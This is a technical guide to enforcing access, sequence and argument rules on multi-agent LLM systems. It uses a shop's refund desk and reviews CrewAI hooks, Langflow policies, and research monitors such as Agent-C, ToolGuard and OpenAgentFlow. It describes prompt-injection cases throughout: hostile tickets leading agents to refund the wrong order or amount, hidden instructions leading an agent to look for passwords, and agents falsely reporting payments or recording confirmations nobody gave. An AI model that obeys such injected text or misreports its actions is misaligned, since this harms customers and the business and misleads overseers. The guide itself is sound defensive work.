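Each additional policy can only shorten the list of allowed resources, lengthen the list of denied ones or tighten a constraint, so a later step cannot relax an earlier limit. If the shop caps refunds at 500 euros and the refund desk's own policy caps them at 100, the cap is 100. If someone raises the desk's figure to 1,000, the cap is 500. The design allows no overrides, so administrators handle emergencies by setting up groups that expire.

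The guarantee covers only the policies that exist. Rajagopalan and Rao specify that a missing policy adds no constraint, so if the shop forgets to write one for `issue_refund`, that layer won't block any refunds.

To delegate a task, an agent issues a signed token that names the sender and receiver, sets a scope and has an expiry date. The receiver may use only those granted permissions that it also holds itself, and no agent can grant more than it received. The Reader never received permission to issue refunds, so it cannot pass that permission to the Payer. The Checker could pass on a permission it had received along with a staff member's approval, much like the grant for order 1043.

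The CrewAI integration gives each crew member its own keys and turns each task into a signed request. A role becomes an attestation, which is a signed claim that the system can verify. In the CrewAI example, a policy lets only agents with a "researcher" attestation query a database. The researcher's query succeeds, but the system blocks the writer's identical query because the writer lacks the attestation, even though its signature is valid. The system now enforces the role, so changing the writer's role text would not give it access to the database.

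In that example, the writer calls the database directly. If the writer instead asked the researcher to run the query, the researcher would become a confused deputy, because its call would carry the right attestation. Preventing this requires both the delegation token and the role check.

Rajagopalan and Rao ran 174 test cases, which covered 11 attack patterns, including the confused deputy, in different variants and framework combinations. They report that the system blocked every attack and no legitimate operations. The tests implement only six of the paper's eight attack categories. For the other two, one of which includes attacks between agents, the paper relies on proofs instead of tests. The results do not include a separate figure for CrewAI.

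A fixed rule that denies access to a password file will deny it every time, and the tests used policies suited to the attacks, which makes the perfect score less surprising. In a real business, administrators have to write suitable policies themselves, and the score is little evidence of how well they would do it.

The delay from these checks is unlikely to deter anyone from using them. Signing a request takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and checking the signature takes slightly less. All the checks on a local tool call take under a millisecond in total, unless an administrator adds a language-model check, which takes 150 to 500 milliseconds.

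The design assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the checking code or get around it. In CrewAI that code can run in the same process as the agents, so a tool that executes arbitrary programs could undermine this assumption. Running the checks in a separate process would be safer for a crew with such a tool.

### Genuine requests from misled agents

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key sent a request and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show why the agent's model wrote the request. When a hostile ticket misleads the Reader, the Reader's software still signs the resulting request with the Reader's real key, so the signature is valid.

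In one of the paper's tests, Rajagopalan and Rao recreated an attack in which hidden instructions in a financial report led an agent to look for stored passwords. The agent's request for the password file had a valid signature, but the system blocked it because a policy denied access to files of that kind.

The refund desk is a harder case because a wrong refund can look just like a right one. Suppose a ticket leads the Checker to look up another customer's order, and a busy employee approves the refund based on the Checker's write-up. The Checker then passes on a genuine grant, the Payer signs a genuine request, and the amount is within the limit. To catch the mistake, the shop would need a policy that compares the customer who wrote the ticket with the customer on the order, using data that no model has rewritten.

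## Rules on the order of tasks and on what passes between them

A tool list determines which tools the Payer has, but not when it may use them. The refund desk should look up an order and get approval before it pays, but it could skip a step even if every agent stayed within its permissions. Developers can limit this with rules on the order of tasks and checks on the text that passes from one task to the next.

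### Fixed order and conditional steps in CrewAI

A ticket can't change the task order in a sequential crew, but the `async_execution` setting can weaken that order. If a developer turns it on for a task, CrewAI starts the next task without waiting for that one to finish. A developer who did this to speed up the Checker could let the Payer start before anyone had asked for approval. Naming the Checker's task in the `context` setting of the Payer's task makes the Payer wait.

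CrewAI can also skip a task based on the previous task's output. According to the *Conditional Tasks* guide, the developer writes a Python function that receives that output, and CrewAI runs the task only if the function returns true. In the guide's example, one agent collects events in San Francisco, and a follow-up task looks for more only if the first agent found fewer than ten. A comment in the sample code is easy to misread as meaning that a true result skips the task, so developers should test both outcomes.

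The refund desk could use a conditional task to ask for approval only when the amount is over 100 euros. As with a router, the condition function should get the amount from the order database. If it used a figure from the previous task's output, a hostile ticket could lead CrewAI to skip the approval, and the Payer's task would still run.

CrewAI's *Flows* documentation describes two ways for a method in a Flow to listen for several others. With `and_`, the method runs once all of them have produced output, and with `or_` it runs as soon as any of them has. If the payment method listened for the lookup and the approval with `or_`, it would run right after the lookup.

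Even `and_` only checks that the approval method has finished, and that method also finishes when the refund is rejected. The refund desk needs a router after the approval method to read the stored decision and return a label such as "approved" or "rejected". The payment method then listens only for "approved".

### Branches decided by code and by models

In a router like that, code picks the branch. Other routing features use a model, and the difference can be hard to see in a diagram. Langflow's If-Else component compares two pieces of text with a fixed operator, such as "equals" or "contains", and sends the message down one of two lines. Its Smart Router component uses a language model to sort the message into categories the user has described. If the refund desk used a Smart Router to separate tickets that need approval from tickets that don't, the model would base its choice on text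 written by customers.

CrewAI's approval feature for Flows pauses the run and asks a person for feedback. If the developer has listed possible outcomes, such as "approved", "rejected" and "needs_revision", a language model reads the person's free-form reply and chooses one. A plain "yes" should cause no trouble, but a member of staff might write "fine, if the parcel is back", and the model would then have to turn a condition into a decision. An approval page with two buttons would avoid this because code could store the answer directly.

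| Mechanism | What selects the next step | Where ticket text can have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential crew | The task list | In the text each task receives |
| Conditional task | A Python function | In the output that the function reads |
| Router in a CrewAI Flow | A Python method | In any stored value that a model wrote |
| Feedback with listed outcomes | A model that reads a person's reply | In the material the person sees |
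| Hierarchical crew | The manager's model | In the choice itself |
| Langflow If-Else | A fixed text comparison | In the compared text, if a model wrote it |
| Langflow Smart Router | A model | In the choice itself |

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) draws the same distinction for multi-agent systems in general. When a coordinating model chooses the next agent, only its decisions determine how agents connect, and access control becomes "probabilistic rather than deterministic". The weakness of fixed pipelines is that they pass harmful text along automatically and later steps treat it as trusted. For systems with a coordinating model, the paper suggests that code check each choice against a list of permitted transitions before the next agent starts, so that the model can still choose, but only among steps the developer has allowed.

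### Output guardrails

An output guardrail acts on a task's output rather than on the order of tasks. If the developer supplies a Python function, it receives the output and returns either true with the output to pass on, or false with an error message. The function may change the output, for instance by trimming it. When it returns false, CrewAI sends the error message back to the agent, which tries again, by default up to three times.

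A task can have several guardrails, which run in order, each on the previous one's result. The `guardrail` setting holds one check and `guardrails` holds a list. If a developer sets both, CrewAI ignores the single check, so someone who added a list of style checks to the Checker's task could switch off an approval check already set in `guardrail`.

Developers can also write a guardrail as a sentence, such as "the text must confirm that staff approved the refund". CrewAI then uses the agent's own model to check whether the output meets that description. This works for checking tone and readability, but it is a weak defense against a hostile ticket. If the ticket has led the Checker's model to write that an approval exists, the same model then checks that claim using only the text.

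A Python function on the Checker's task could instead look up the order in the approval system and return false if it finds no approval. In CrewAI's sample code, the function also returns false when its validation code fails, so a broken check doesn't let the output through. Developers should still test whether the crew stops once the retries run out, because the guardrail prevents an unapproved refund only if the Payer's task never starts.

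The main limit of guardrails is that they run after the task. A guardrail on the Payer's task would check a report about a refund that the shop had already paid. If the report failed the check, the Payer could retry the task up to three times by default, with access to `issue_refund` each time. A badly formatted report could thus lead to a second payment unless the tool itself blocks repeat refunds on the same order.

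Moving the guardrail to the Checker's task also leaves a gap. The function may confirm that staff approved a refund on order 1043, but the Payer's model then writes the payment call and may name order 1044 instead. To catch the mismatch, a check has to run when the call is made and have access to a record of the earlier steps.

### A sequence rule as an automaton

A finite automaton can define such a check exactly. It has a fixed set of states, a starting state and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for some combinations of state and action. A program called a monitor observes the run and stores the current state *q*. When an agent requests action *a*, the monitor looks up δ(*q*, *a*). If δ gives a next state, the monitor allows the action and moves to that state. Otherwise, it blocks the action and stays in *q*.

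For an order *x* that needs approval, the refund desk could use four states:

| State of order *x* | lookup(*x*) | approve(*x*) | pay(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Looked up | Block | Block |
| Looked up | Looked up | Approved | Block |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Block | Block |

Here approve(*x*) stands for a decision that the staff approval system records. The Checker only requests that decision when it calls `request_approval`. A monitor that counted the call as approval would let the Payer refund an order after a member of staff had refused.

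Suppose the actions are lookup(1043), approve(1043) and pay(1043). The order moves from New to Looked up, then to Approved and Paid, and the monitor allows every step. A second pay(1043) would have no transition from Paid, so the monitor would block it.

Suppose two orders are open at once and a misleading ticket causes the Payer to refund the wrong one. The table shows what happens when the monitor stores a state for each order and when it stores a single state for the whole desk.

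| Action | State of order 1043 | State of order 1044 | Single shared state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | New | New | New |
| lookup(1043) | Looked up | New | Looked up |
| lookup(1044) | Looked up | Looked up | Looked up |
| approve(1043) | Approved | Looked up | Approved |
| pay(1044) | Approved | Looked up (payment blocked) | Paid (payment allowed) |

A monitor that keeps a separate state for each order blocks the payment for order 1044 because nobody approved that order. If the orders share one state, the monitor allows the payment because order 1043 was approved. It would then also block the legitimate refund on order 1043, because the shared state records the desk's work as done.

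The monitor therefore needs a table of states with one row per order. The table should be in a database outside any single run, because staff may approve a refund on Monday that the desk pays on Tuesday. Storing approvals in the run's own state can also cause errors, because CrewAI's Flows can start a new run from a saved copy of an earlier run's state. If that state held a single true-or-false value for "approved", the new run would start out approved, even if it dealt with another customer.

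If two runs overlap, both could read "Approved" for order 1043 before either writes "Paid", and the shop would pay twice. To prevent this, the database has to check and change the state in one indivisible operation.

### The same rule as a formula

Past-time temporal logic is a notation for rules that refer to earlier steps. In it, G φ means that φ holds at every step of a run, and O φ (read "once φ") means that φ held at the current step or an earlier one. The rule that every payment for order *x* was preceded by approval of order *x* becomes

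G ∀*x* (pay(*x*) → O approve(*x*))

The blocked run above ends with pay(1044). No earlier step contains approve(1044), so O approve(1044) is false and the run breaks the rule. The variable *x* ties the payment and the approval to one order, as the separate rows do in the table of states.

The formula is less strict than the automaton. After one approval of order 1043, it allows any number of payments on that order, because each has an approval before it. A stricter version needs two more operators. Y φ means that φ held at the previous step. φ S ψ (read "φ since ψ") means that ψ held at some step up to now and φ has held at every step after it.

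G ∀*x* (pay(*x*) → Y (¬pay(*x*) S approve(*x*)))

This version requires an approval before each payment, with no other payment between the two. A second refund on the same order would need a second approval. The English phrase "no payment before approval" could mean either version, so a developer who writes the rule as code has to choose one.

### What blocking cannot achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to halt a run can enforce only safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. The approval rule is a safety property because the unapproved payment is the step that breaks it, and the monitor can halt the run just before that step.

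By contrast, such a monitor can't enforce the rule that the desk eventually pays every approved refund. At any point in a run, a missing payment might still follow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which it should intervene, and halting the run would only prevent the payment.

If the shop promises payment within 14 days, software can detect on the fifteenth day that the desk has broken the promise, but stopping the agents still won't pay the customer. Another component has to act, such as a scheduled program that lists approved but unpaid orders and alerts staff. Before choosing a tool, developers should therefore separate requirements a monitor can enforce, such as "never pay without approval", from those that need a component to do the work when the agents don't, such as "always answer the customer".

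### Separation of duty

Some rules depend on who performed the earlier steps as well as on their order. One example is separation of duty, the principle that no one person should control every step of a sensitive process. Elisa Bertino, Elena Ferrari and Vijayalakshmi Atluri formalized it in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems* (1999), which deals with software that assigns office tasks to people.

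Their example happens to be a refund. A clerk prepares a check for a tax refund, and two different managers each decide whether to approve it. A further manager combines the decisions, and a clerk other than the first one issues or cancels the check. Role-based access control alone can't express this. Every clerk has permission to prepare checks and to issue them, but the same clerk may not do both for the same refund. For the shop's refund desk, the equivalent rule would be

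performer(approve, *x*) ≠ performer(pay, *x*) for every order *x*

Bertino and colleagues also addressed the problem that such rules can leave a process with nobody eligible to finish it. If an office has three managers and all three vote on a refund, none is left who may combine the decisions. Their system checks the constraints for consistency and plans who will do each task in advance, so that each remaining task still has someone who may perform it.

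The principle is somewhat less effective for agents than for people. It works among people because a fraud needs two dishonest employees. The Checker and the Payer are separate agents, but they may run on the same model, and both read text that began as the same ticket, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. A staff member who sees the order data directly, or code that never reads the ticket, gives the refund desk a more independent check than a second agent with a different role text.

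### Agent-C

Several research systems put sequence rules into practice. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each tool call against everything the agent has done so far. It keeps a trace, a record of every call with its arguments, its result and relevant facts from the tool's database. A new call goes through these steps:

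1. The model writes a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to a copy of the trace and translates the trace and the rules into formulas of first-order logic.
3. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy formulas, checks whether the run could still continue in a way that obeys every rule.
4. If it could, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
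5. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message instead.

A trace τ complies with a set of rules Ψ if τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable. So a run in which a required step hasn't happened yet still passes, as long as the step could happen later.

The rule language has a predicate called `Before`, which corresponds to the approval formula. One of the paper's rules lets a retail agent fetch an order's details only after it has looked up the customer by email. The rule also requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that it belongs to the customer the agent found. The last condition ties the two calls to one order, and is close to the comparison between ticket author and order owner that the refund desk lacked. But it depends on identifying the customer correctly, and anyone who knows a customer's email address could pass this identification check.

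Another predicate, `After`, requires that some call follow another, such as closing a file after opening it. The limit that Schneider described applies here. If the model tries to end the run while a required call is missing, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state. The paper's proof of compliance covers runs that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 hostile scenarios to each set, in which the customer wants something the written policy forbids. The table gives results in per cent, without and with Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

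| Model and setting | Followed policy | Completed task | Hostile customer succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 → 100 | 76.5 → 80.5 | 29.4 → 0 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 → 100 | 71.0 → 73.6 | 3.9 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 → 100 | 42.0 → 43.5 | 11.8 → 0 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 → 100 | 38.0 → 42.8 | 2.0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 → 100 | 25.5 → 53.3 | 13.7 → 0 |

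The policy was in the prompt, so the figures without Agent-C show how well advisory constraints hold, which is rarely measured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in most ordinary retail tasks, but hostile customers got what they wanted in 5 of the 17 retail scenarios. In one, the model tried to refund a purchase to a payment method other than the one used to buy it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

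The perfect scores are less informative than they look because Agent-C blocks every call that breaks its rules, and the researchers wrote those rules from the same policy they used for scoring. The completion rates are more informative, since blocking could have left the agents stuck. Instead, the agents completed more tasks within the policy, apparently because a model whose call fails often finds a permitted way to continue.

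AgentSpec, an earlier system that also enforces written rules in code, brought Qwen3-32B to 84 per cent compliance on the retail tasks. DynaGuard, which uses a separate language model to check whether each call fits the policy, reached 77 per cent, but the agent completed fewer than 10 per cent of its tasks. On the airline tasks, however, the same model completed slightly more with AgentSpec (38.7 per cent) than with Agent-C (35.8 per cent).

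The checks also slow tasks down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average, compared with 333 seconds without any checks. A refund desk that answers tickets by email could accept this delay more easily than one that uses live chat.

Some policies in the tests require the customer's confirmation before the agent acts, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only records the confirmation in the trace. The agent's model controls when to call this tool, so a misled model could record a confirmation that nobody gave, and the sequence rule would then allow the next action. At the refund desk, the approval system should write that record instead of the agent.

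### Rules that a model writes

Writing sequence rules by hand takes effort and some training in logic, so researchers have tried having language models write them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes how ControlValve, a defense from 2025, does this for each new task. Before the run, a language model draws a graph of the permitted calls between agents and writes plain-language rules for each connection. During the run, code first checks that each call follows the graph. A second model then judges whether the call's content and context fit the rules for that connection.

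At the refund desk, such a graph might permit calls from the Reader to the Checker and from the Checker to the Payer. A direct call from the Reader to the Payer would fail the code check, whatever reason the Reader gave. The plain-language rules, such as "pay only approved orders", would be less reliable because a model judges them.

ControlValve applies control-flow integrity, a concept from conventional software security that restricts a program to paths permitted by a policy. For multi-agent systems, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines it as confining a run to a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. ControlValve meets the requirement for trusted information because its model writes the graph of permitted connections before reading any outside text. The protection still depends on the quality of that graph, because any unneeded connection the model permits stays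 open until the task ends.

*AGENTGUARD* (Chen and Cong, 2025), a prototype from a 2024 hackathon, uses an agent's own model to derive restrictions from harmful behavior. It asks the model to list dangerous ways of combining the agent's tools, then runs these combinations in a controlled environment to confirm the harm. The model then writes rules to prevent them, and the system runs the combinations again to see whether the rules work. The rules are for SELinux, a Linux security feature that uses labels to decide which programs may access which files.

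Chen and Cong tested the first half of the process on Aider, a coding agent, using GPT-4o, with fairly good results. The model at first invented tools that the agent didn't have, but did so less when it had to list the real ones first. Most of the test programs it wrote ran without errors.

The problem was the rules, which GPT-4o wrote with labels that didn't exist on the computer, such as one for "sensitive" files. Its attempts to create the labels mostly failed. Chen and Cong report that "only a very few" of the many rules could be applied and passed the final test, but they don't give a count. A working rule of this kind would protect a file at all times, but it wouldn't set an order of steps, such as approval before payment.

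Kamath and colleagues had better results with a newer model and a simpler rule language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the English retail policy into Agent-C rules, and a Qwen3-8B agent scored the same under these rules as under the handwritten ones, with full compliance and 42 per cent of tasks completed. Claude had added some unnecessary checks. Because both the model and the rule language changed between the two experiments, we can't tell which explains the improvement. For a refund desk with a handful of rules, having a model draft them and a person review them seems reasonable, since the person can test the draft on example traces like the ones above before relying on it.

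### Rules that see one action and rules that see the whole session

Enforcing a sequence rule requires a record of the earlier steps, and in a multi-agent system different agents take those steps. A monitor attached to the Payer records only `issue_refund` and `send_email`, not approvals, so it would have to block every refund that needs approval or allow them all. The refund desk therefore needs one shared record for all its agents.

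Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, measured how much a shared record matters by comparing two versions of AgentSpec with identical rules. One version had access only to the action an agent was about to take, while the other also had access to earlier actions in the same session, including those of other agents. The test cases mixed harmless actions with actions the policy should block, such as an agent copying a private phone number from the contacts into an outgoing email.

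| Test set | What the rules could see | Correct decisions | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases | Pending action only | 42.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 cases | Whole session | 93.0% | 94.2% | 8.6% |
| 200 cases | Pending action only | 36.5% | 17.0% | 0% |
| 200 cases | Whole session | 90.5% | 94.8% | 23.4% |

On the larger set, the rules applied to one action at a time blocked nothing, so their score of 42.7 per cent is just the share of harmless cases. With the session record, the same rules stopped most harmful actions, but on the smaller set they also blocked 11 of 47 harmless ones. At that error rate, a refund desk would send many honest customers to a human.

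The gap measures the value of history more than the value of watching several agents, because some sessions involve a single agent that moves data between applications. Chen and colleagues also wrote the cases themselves, and many of the cases depend on an earlier step, so the gap could be much smaller in a collection of everyday tasks.

More context doesn't help every kind of check. Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, decided 87.3 per cent of the 300 cases correctly when it saw only the current action, but only 73.3 per cent when it also saw the earlier steps as plain text. The rules could search a structured list of actions, whereas Llama Guard had to work out from the text where each value came from.

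OpenAgentFlow passes every action through a single checkpoint before it takes effect, whether the agent clicks a button, calls a tool or uses another program's interface. When a tool returns a sensitive value, the checkpoint records the value and its source. If the value turns up in a later action, the checkpoint applies the rule for that source and destination. It uses its own records rather than the agent's account of where a value came from, so a misled agent can't relabel private data as public.

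OpenAgentFlow decided 95.5 per cent of the 200 cases correctly and blocked 3 of the 47 harmless actions, clearly better than the session version of AgentSpec. On the 300 cases, OpenAgentFlow scored 94 per cent and the session version of AgentSpec 93 per cent. Most of OpenAgentFlow's errors there came from failing to recognize altered private values or mistaking harmless numbers for private ones. Its fixed checks nearly always take under half a millisecond. Like any checkpoint, it cannot stop actions that reach a system by another route.

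Chen and colleagues also ran both systems on 1,220 recorded tool calls from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. AgentSpec with the session record caught about 60 per cent of the unsafe calls. OpenAgentFlow caught 97 per cent and intervened in 2 per cent of the safe ones, but it left the final decision on 502 of the calls to a language model. Fixed rules did much worse on these varied tasks than on cases with a known policy. The refund desk's approval rule is a known policy because it names exact events in the shop's own systems, and code can check it without a model.

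## Rules checked before each tool call

The tool list and the task order can both allow a refund that is wrong. Suppose a customer who paid 80 euros for order 1052 writes a ticket that leads the Payer's model to request a refund of 800 euros. `issue_refund` is on the Payer's tool list. The Checker has looked up the order, and an 80-euro order needs no approval, so the task order also permits the payment. The mistake is in the amount, which is an argument of the tool call. To catch it, code has to compare the arguments with the shop's records after the model writes the call and before the tool runs.

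### An argument rule for refunds

Let *x* be the order and *a* the amount in the call, and let *t* be the ticket that started the run. The shop's database holds paid(*x*), the amount the customer paid, and refunded(*x*), the total of earlier refunds on the order. The desk allows the call exactly when

author(*t*) = buyer(*x*) and 0 < *a* ≤ paid(*x*) − refunded(*x*) and (refunded(*x*) + *a* ≤ 100 or approved(*x*, *a*))

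Under this rule, the ticket's author must be the buyer, the refund can't exceed what is left of the payment, and staff must approve any refund that takes the order's total refunds above 100 euros. The table applies the rule to tickets the buyer wrote.

| Order | Paid | Refunded earlier | Amount in the call | Staff approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1052 | 80 | 0 | 800 | None | Block, because the customer paid only 80 |
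| 1052 | 80 | 0 | 80 | None | Allow |
| 1052 | 80 | 50 | 50 | None | Block, because only 30 is left |
| 1060 | 300 | 75 | 75 | None | Block, because the total would be 150 |
| 1060 | 300 | 75 | 75 | For 75 | Allow |

A simpler rule that compared each refund with the order's price would catch the 800-euro refund but miss the third and fourth rows, where the problem is the sum of several refunds.

Only *x* and *a* should come from the model. The code that starts the run has to store the ticket number, and the check has to use it to look up the ticket's author. If the model supplied the author instead, a misled model could name the buyer and the comparison would succeed.

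Even with the right data, the rule can't determine whether a customer deserves a refund, so a buyer who falsely reports a broken lamp can still get 80 euros back.

### A tool call through CrewAI's hooks

In CrewAI, a developer can put this rule in a hook, a function that the framework calls at a fixed point. The current way to write one, a decorator named `@on`, arrived with version 1.15.3 in July 2026, according to CrewAI, and older decorators still work. As CrewAI's *Tool Call Hooks* guide describes it, a call to `issue_refund` goes through these steps:

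1. The Payer's model writes the call.
2. CrewAI runs the hooks for the point `PRE_TOOL_CALL`. Hooks that cover every crew in the process run first, followed by hooks for this crew alone.
3. Each hook receives the tool's name and arguments, along with the agent, the task and the crew.
4. A hook can do nothing, change the arguments, or block the call by raising an exception named `HookAborted` with a reason. After a block, CrewAI skips the remaining hooks at this point.
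5. If no hook has blocked the call, the tool runs.
6. CrewAI runs the hooks for `POST_TOOL_CALL`, even after a blocked call, so a log can include every attempt.

When a hook blocks the refund, the model receives the message "Tool execution blocked by hook. Tool: issue_refund". The message doesn't include the reason, which goes to CrewAI's monitoring events. The run continues, and the model may try another amount, which the hook also checks, or wrongly report that it has paid. The next task could then email the customer about a refund that never happened, so the notification should depend on the payment record rather than the Payer's report.

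Developers can limit a hook to certain tools or certain agents. For the refund rule, a filter on the tool name is safer because it covers every agent that calls `issue_refund`, including one that got the tool through a task's tool list. A filter on agents compares role names, so the check would stop applying to the Payer if someone reworded its role.

A tool filter can also stop matching, for example after someone renames the tool or upgrades the framework. According to Releasebot, version 1.15.42, from November 2026, changed how CrewAI names tools that start with a digit, so a filter with the old name might no longer work. A test that sends a forbidden call after each upgrade would reveal the problem.

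A hook could cut the 800 euros to 80, but the model might still tell the customer to expect 800, the amount in its original call. Blocking the call avoids this mismatch. Hooks that do change arguments must edit the existing set, because the tool never receives a replacement set.

One of CrewAI's samples also limits each tool to ten calls per minute, which could slow down a series of wrong refunds. It keeps its count in memory, so restarting the program resets the count, and two copies of the program count separately. Another sample rejects file paths that contain certain characters. Filters that search a command or path for forbidden text are generally weak, because people can usually write the same command or path another way.

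Hooks apply only to calls that pass through CrewAI's tool-running code. If another part of the shop's software calls the payment service directly, no hook runs. Hooks can also miss calls inside the framework. In September 2026, CrewAI fixed its hooks around model calls so that they run on every path and a refusal takes effect. That fix didn't concern tool calls, but the earlier gap is a reason to put the most important rules inside `issue_refund` as well.

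### When the check itself breaks

A check can crash, for instance because the order database is down. The check fails open if the action then proceeds, and fails closed if the action stops. CrewAI's *Execution Hooks* guide states that only `HookAborted` stops an operation. CrewAI ignores any other exception a hook raises, so that one faulty hook can't crash a run.

Letting the call through after a hook error is sensible if the hook only writes a log, but with the refund rule, the desk pays without a check whenever the database is unreachable. The model's output can also cause an error. If the model wrote the amount as text and the tool's input format allowed it, comparing the amount with a number would raise an error in Python, and CrewAI would let the call through.

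To make the hook fail closed, a developer can turn every error into a `HookAborted`:

```python
from crewai.hooks import on, HookAborted, InterceptionPoint

@on(InterceptionPoint.PRE_TOOL_CALL, tools=["issue_refund"])
def check_refund(ctx):
    try:
        allowed = refund_is_allowed(ctx.tool_input)
    except Exception:
        raise HookAborted(reason="refund check failed", source="refund-rule")
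    if allowed is not True:
        raise HookAborted(reason="refund not allowed", source="refund-rule")
```

`refund_is_allowed` is the shop's own function and contains the argument rule. The last condition tests for exactly `True`, so the hook also blocks the refund if the function returns no value. The database query needs a time limit because CrewAI's hooks are synchronous, and a stalled query would hold up the run. If the query exceeds the limit, it raises an error and the hook blocks the refund.

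The pattern can't help if CrewAI never calls the hook, perhaps because nobody loaded the file that contains it. A rule inside `issue_refund` doesn't have this weakness. If the check comes before the payment and crashes, the payment doesn't run unless the function catches the error and continues.

CrewAI's monitoring may not reveal a crashed check either, because its event for each hook point has three listed outcomes (proceeded, modified and aborted), none of which indicates an error. Developers should therefore log errors inside the hook and test it by disconnecting the database and confirming that the desk pays nothing.

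Developers have to build this protection themselves or get it from a vendor. CrewAI describes no built-in provider that holds a list of permitted calls and fails closed, and none appears in its changelog for 24 June to 9 September 2026 or in the release notes that Releasebot collected for 23 October to 24 November. APort, a vendor of agent guardrails, offers a CrewAI package that uses the ordinary hook and blocks a call by returning `False`, the older method. Before relying on such a package, the shop should find out whether it also returns `False` when its own policy check breaks.

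### From written policies to code in Langflow

With Langflow's Policies component, which is still in beta, users don't have to write the check by hand. The component uses ToolGuard, an IBM Research system that uses a language model to turn written rules into Python code. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues introduced ToolGuard in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025).

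ToolGuard writes its checks before the agent runs. A model matches each rule to the tools it affects and writes examples of calls that follow or break it. ToolGuard turns the examples into tests, and a model writes a Python function for each rule. If a function fails a test or an automatic check of its data types, the model tries again, up to a set number of attempts. When the agent tries to call a tool, ToolGuard runs all the functions that apply to that tool and allows the call only if they all succeed.

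At run time, a guard can use the call's arguments, the conversation so far, and read-only tools. The conversation is the weakest source for an approval rule because the customer and the agent's model wrote it, so the refund desk's guard should look up approval in the staff system.

In Langflow's clinic example, the policy is "Only Gold customers are eligible for a 10% discount on all doctor appointments." A user enters this sentence, chooses a model and runs the component in Generate mode, in which the model writes Python code to enforce the policy. Langflow displays the files, which the user can edit. After approving them, the user switches to Guard mode, in which the component uses the saved code, rather than a model, to check whether a booking complies.

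Langflow warns against vague policies such as "validate properly" and recommends rules that code can check from a call's arguments or from stored data. Even the clinic's policy doesn't specify whether a Silver customer may have five per cent off, or whether a Gold customer may have twenty. A more exact policy would require customers whose record shows Gold membership to pay 90 per cent of the list price and everyone else to pay the full price.

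The automatic tests can't resolve such questions because the model generates them from the same reading of the policy as the code. If the code is based on the assumption that only discounts of exactly ten per cent matter, the tests will be too, and the code will pass them. A reviewer should therefore write a few test bookings before looking at the generated ones.

When the component is switched off, its output is still named `guarded_tools` but contains the original tools, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documentation. The connections on the canvas also stay in place, so someone who reviews only the diagram could easily miss that the component is off.

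Guard mode reuses saved code, so editing the text of a policy changes nothing until someone generates the code again. The code is stored in a project folder, called `my_project` by default, and Langflow advises giving each flow its own folder. Two flows that keep the default name could end up with each other's rules. Guard mode also needs valid code in the folder, and users should test whether the agent stops or runs unguarded when the folder is empty.

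### How well generated guards work

Zwerdling and colleagues tested ToolGuard on the airline tasks of τ-bench, which Kamath and colleagues later used for Agent-C. The agent has 14 tools and a written policy on matters such as cancellations, baggage and payment.

Matching rules to tools was the first source of error. With GPT-4o, ToolGuard found 77 per cent of the policy passages that people had assigned to the tools, and 88 per cent of the passages it picked were correct. The omissions matter more, because a reviewer can easily delete a rule that doesn't belong but may not notice one that is missing. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document, which a real company handbook might also contain.

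The researchers then ran the generated code on 61 human-written tests. GPT-4.1's code passed 82 per cent on average when the model worked from a correct list of rules, and 75 per cent with the automatic one. GPT-4o's passed only 31 per cent. Most failures were on permitted calls, often because the guard contained invented code and couldn't finish running. In ToolGuard's design, such a failure blocks a legitimate booking, which is inconvenient but safer than allowing a forbidden one. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a person still has to check for them.

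Despite the errors, the guards raised the success rate for a single attempt from 45 to 68.5 per cent on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The share of these tasks that the agent completed correctly in all ten attempts rose from 22.7 to 50 per cent. Showing the agent the policy again before each action raised that share only to 27.3 per cent.

Half of the tasks still failed at least once in ten attempts. Some failures have nothing to do with policy, such as when an agent misunderstands the request. ToolGuard, like any check that only blocks calls, also can't help when the agent wrongly refuses to cancel a flight.

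### How much of a policy fits into code

A refund limit is easy to write as code, but a company's policy also covers matters such as politeness. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how much of a policy can be enforced in code. They use the term "symbolic guardrails" for checks that rely on fixed logic rather than a model's judgment.

They analyzed the policies of three test sets, one for an airline's customer service, one for an in-car voice assistant and one for an assistant that handles medical records. After they removed sentences that weren't requirements for the agent, 126 requirements remained.

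| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-Bench) | 51 | 42 |
| Car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The medical policy lowers the total. Language models wrote it for the study because the original test set had no medical policy. For the other two policies, the share is 59 of 69, or 86 per cent. All three agents have a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, which makes rules easier to list. A general assistant that can browse the web and run programs would be much harder to cover.

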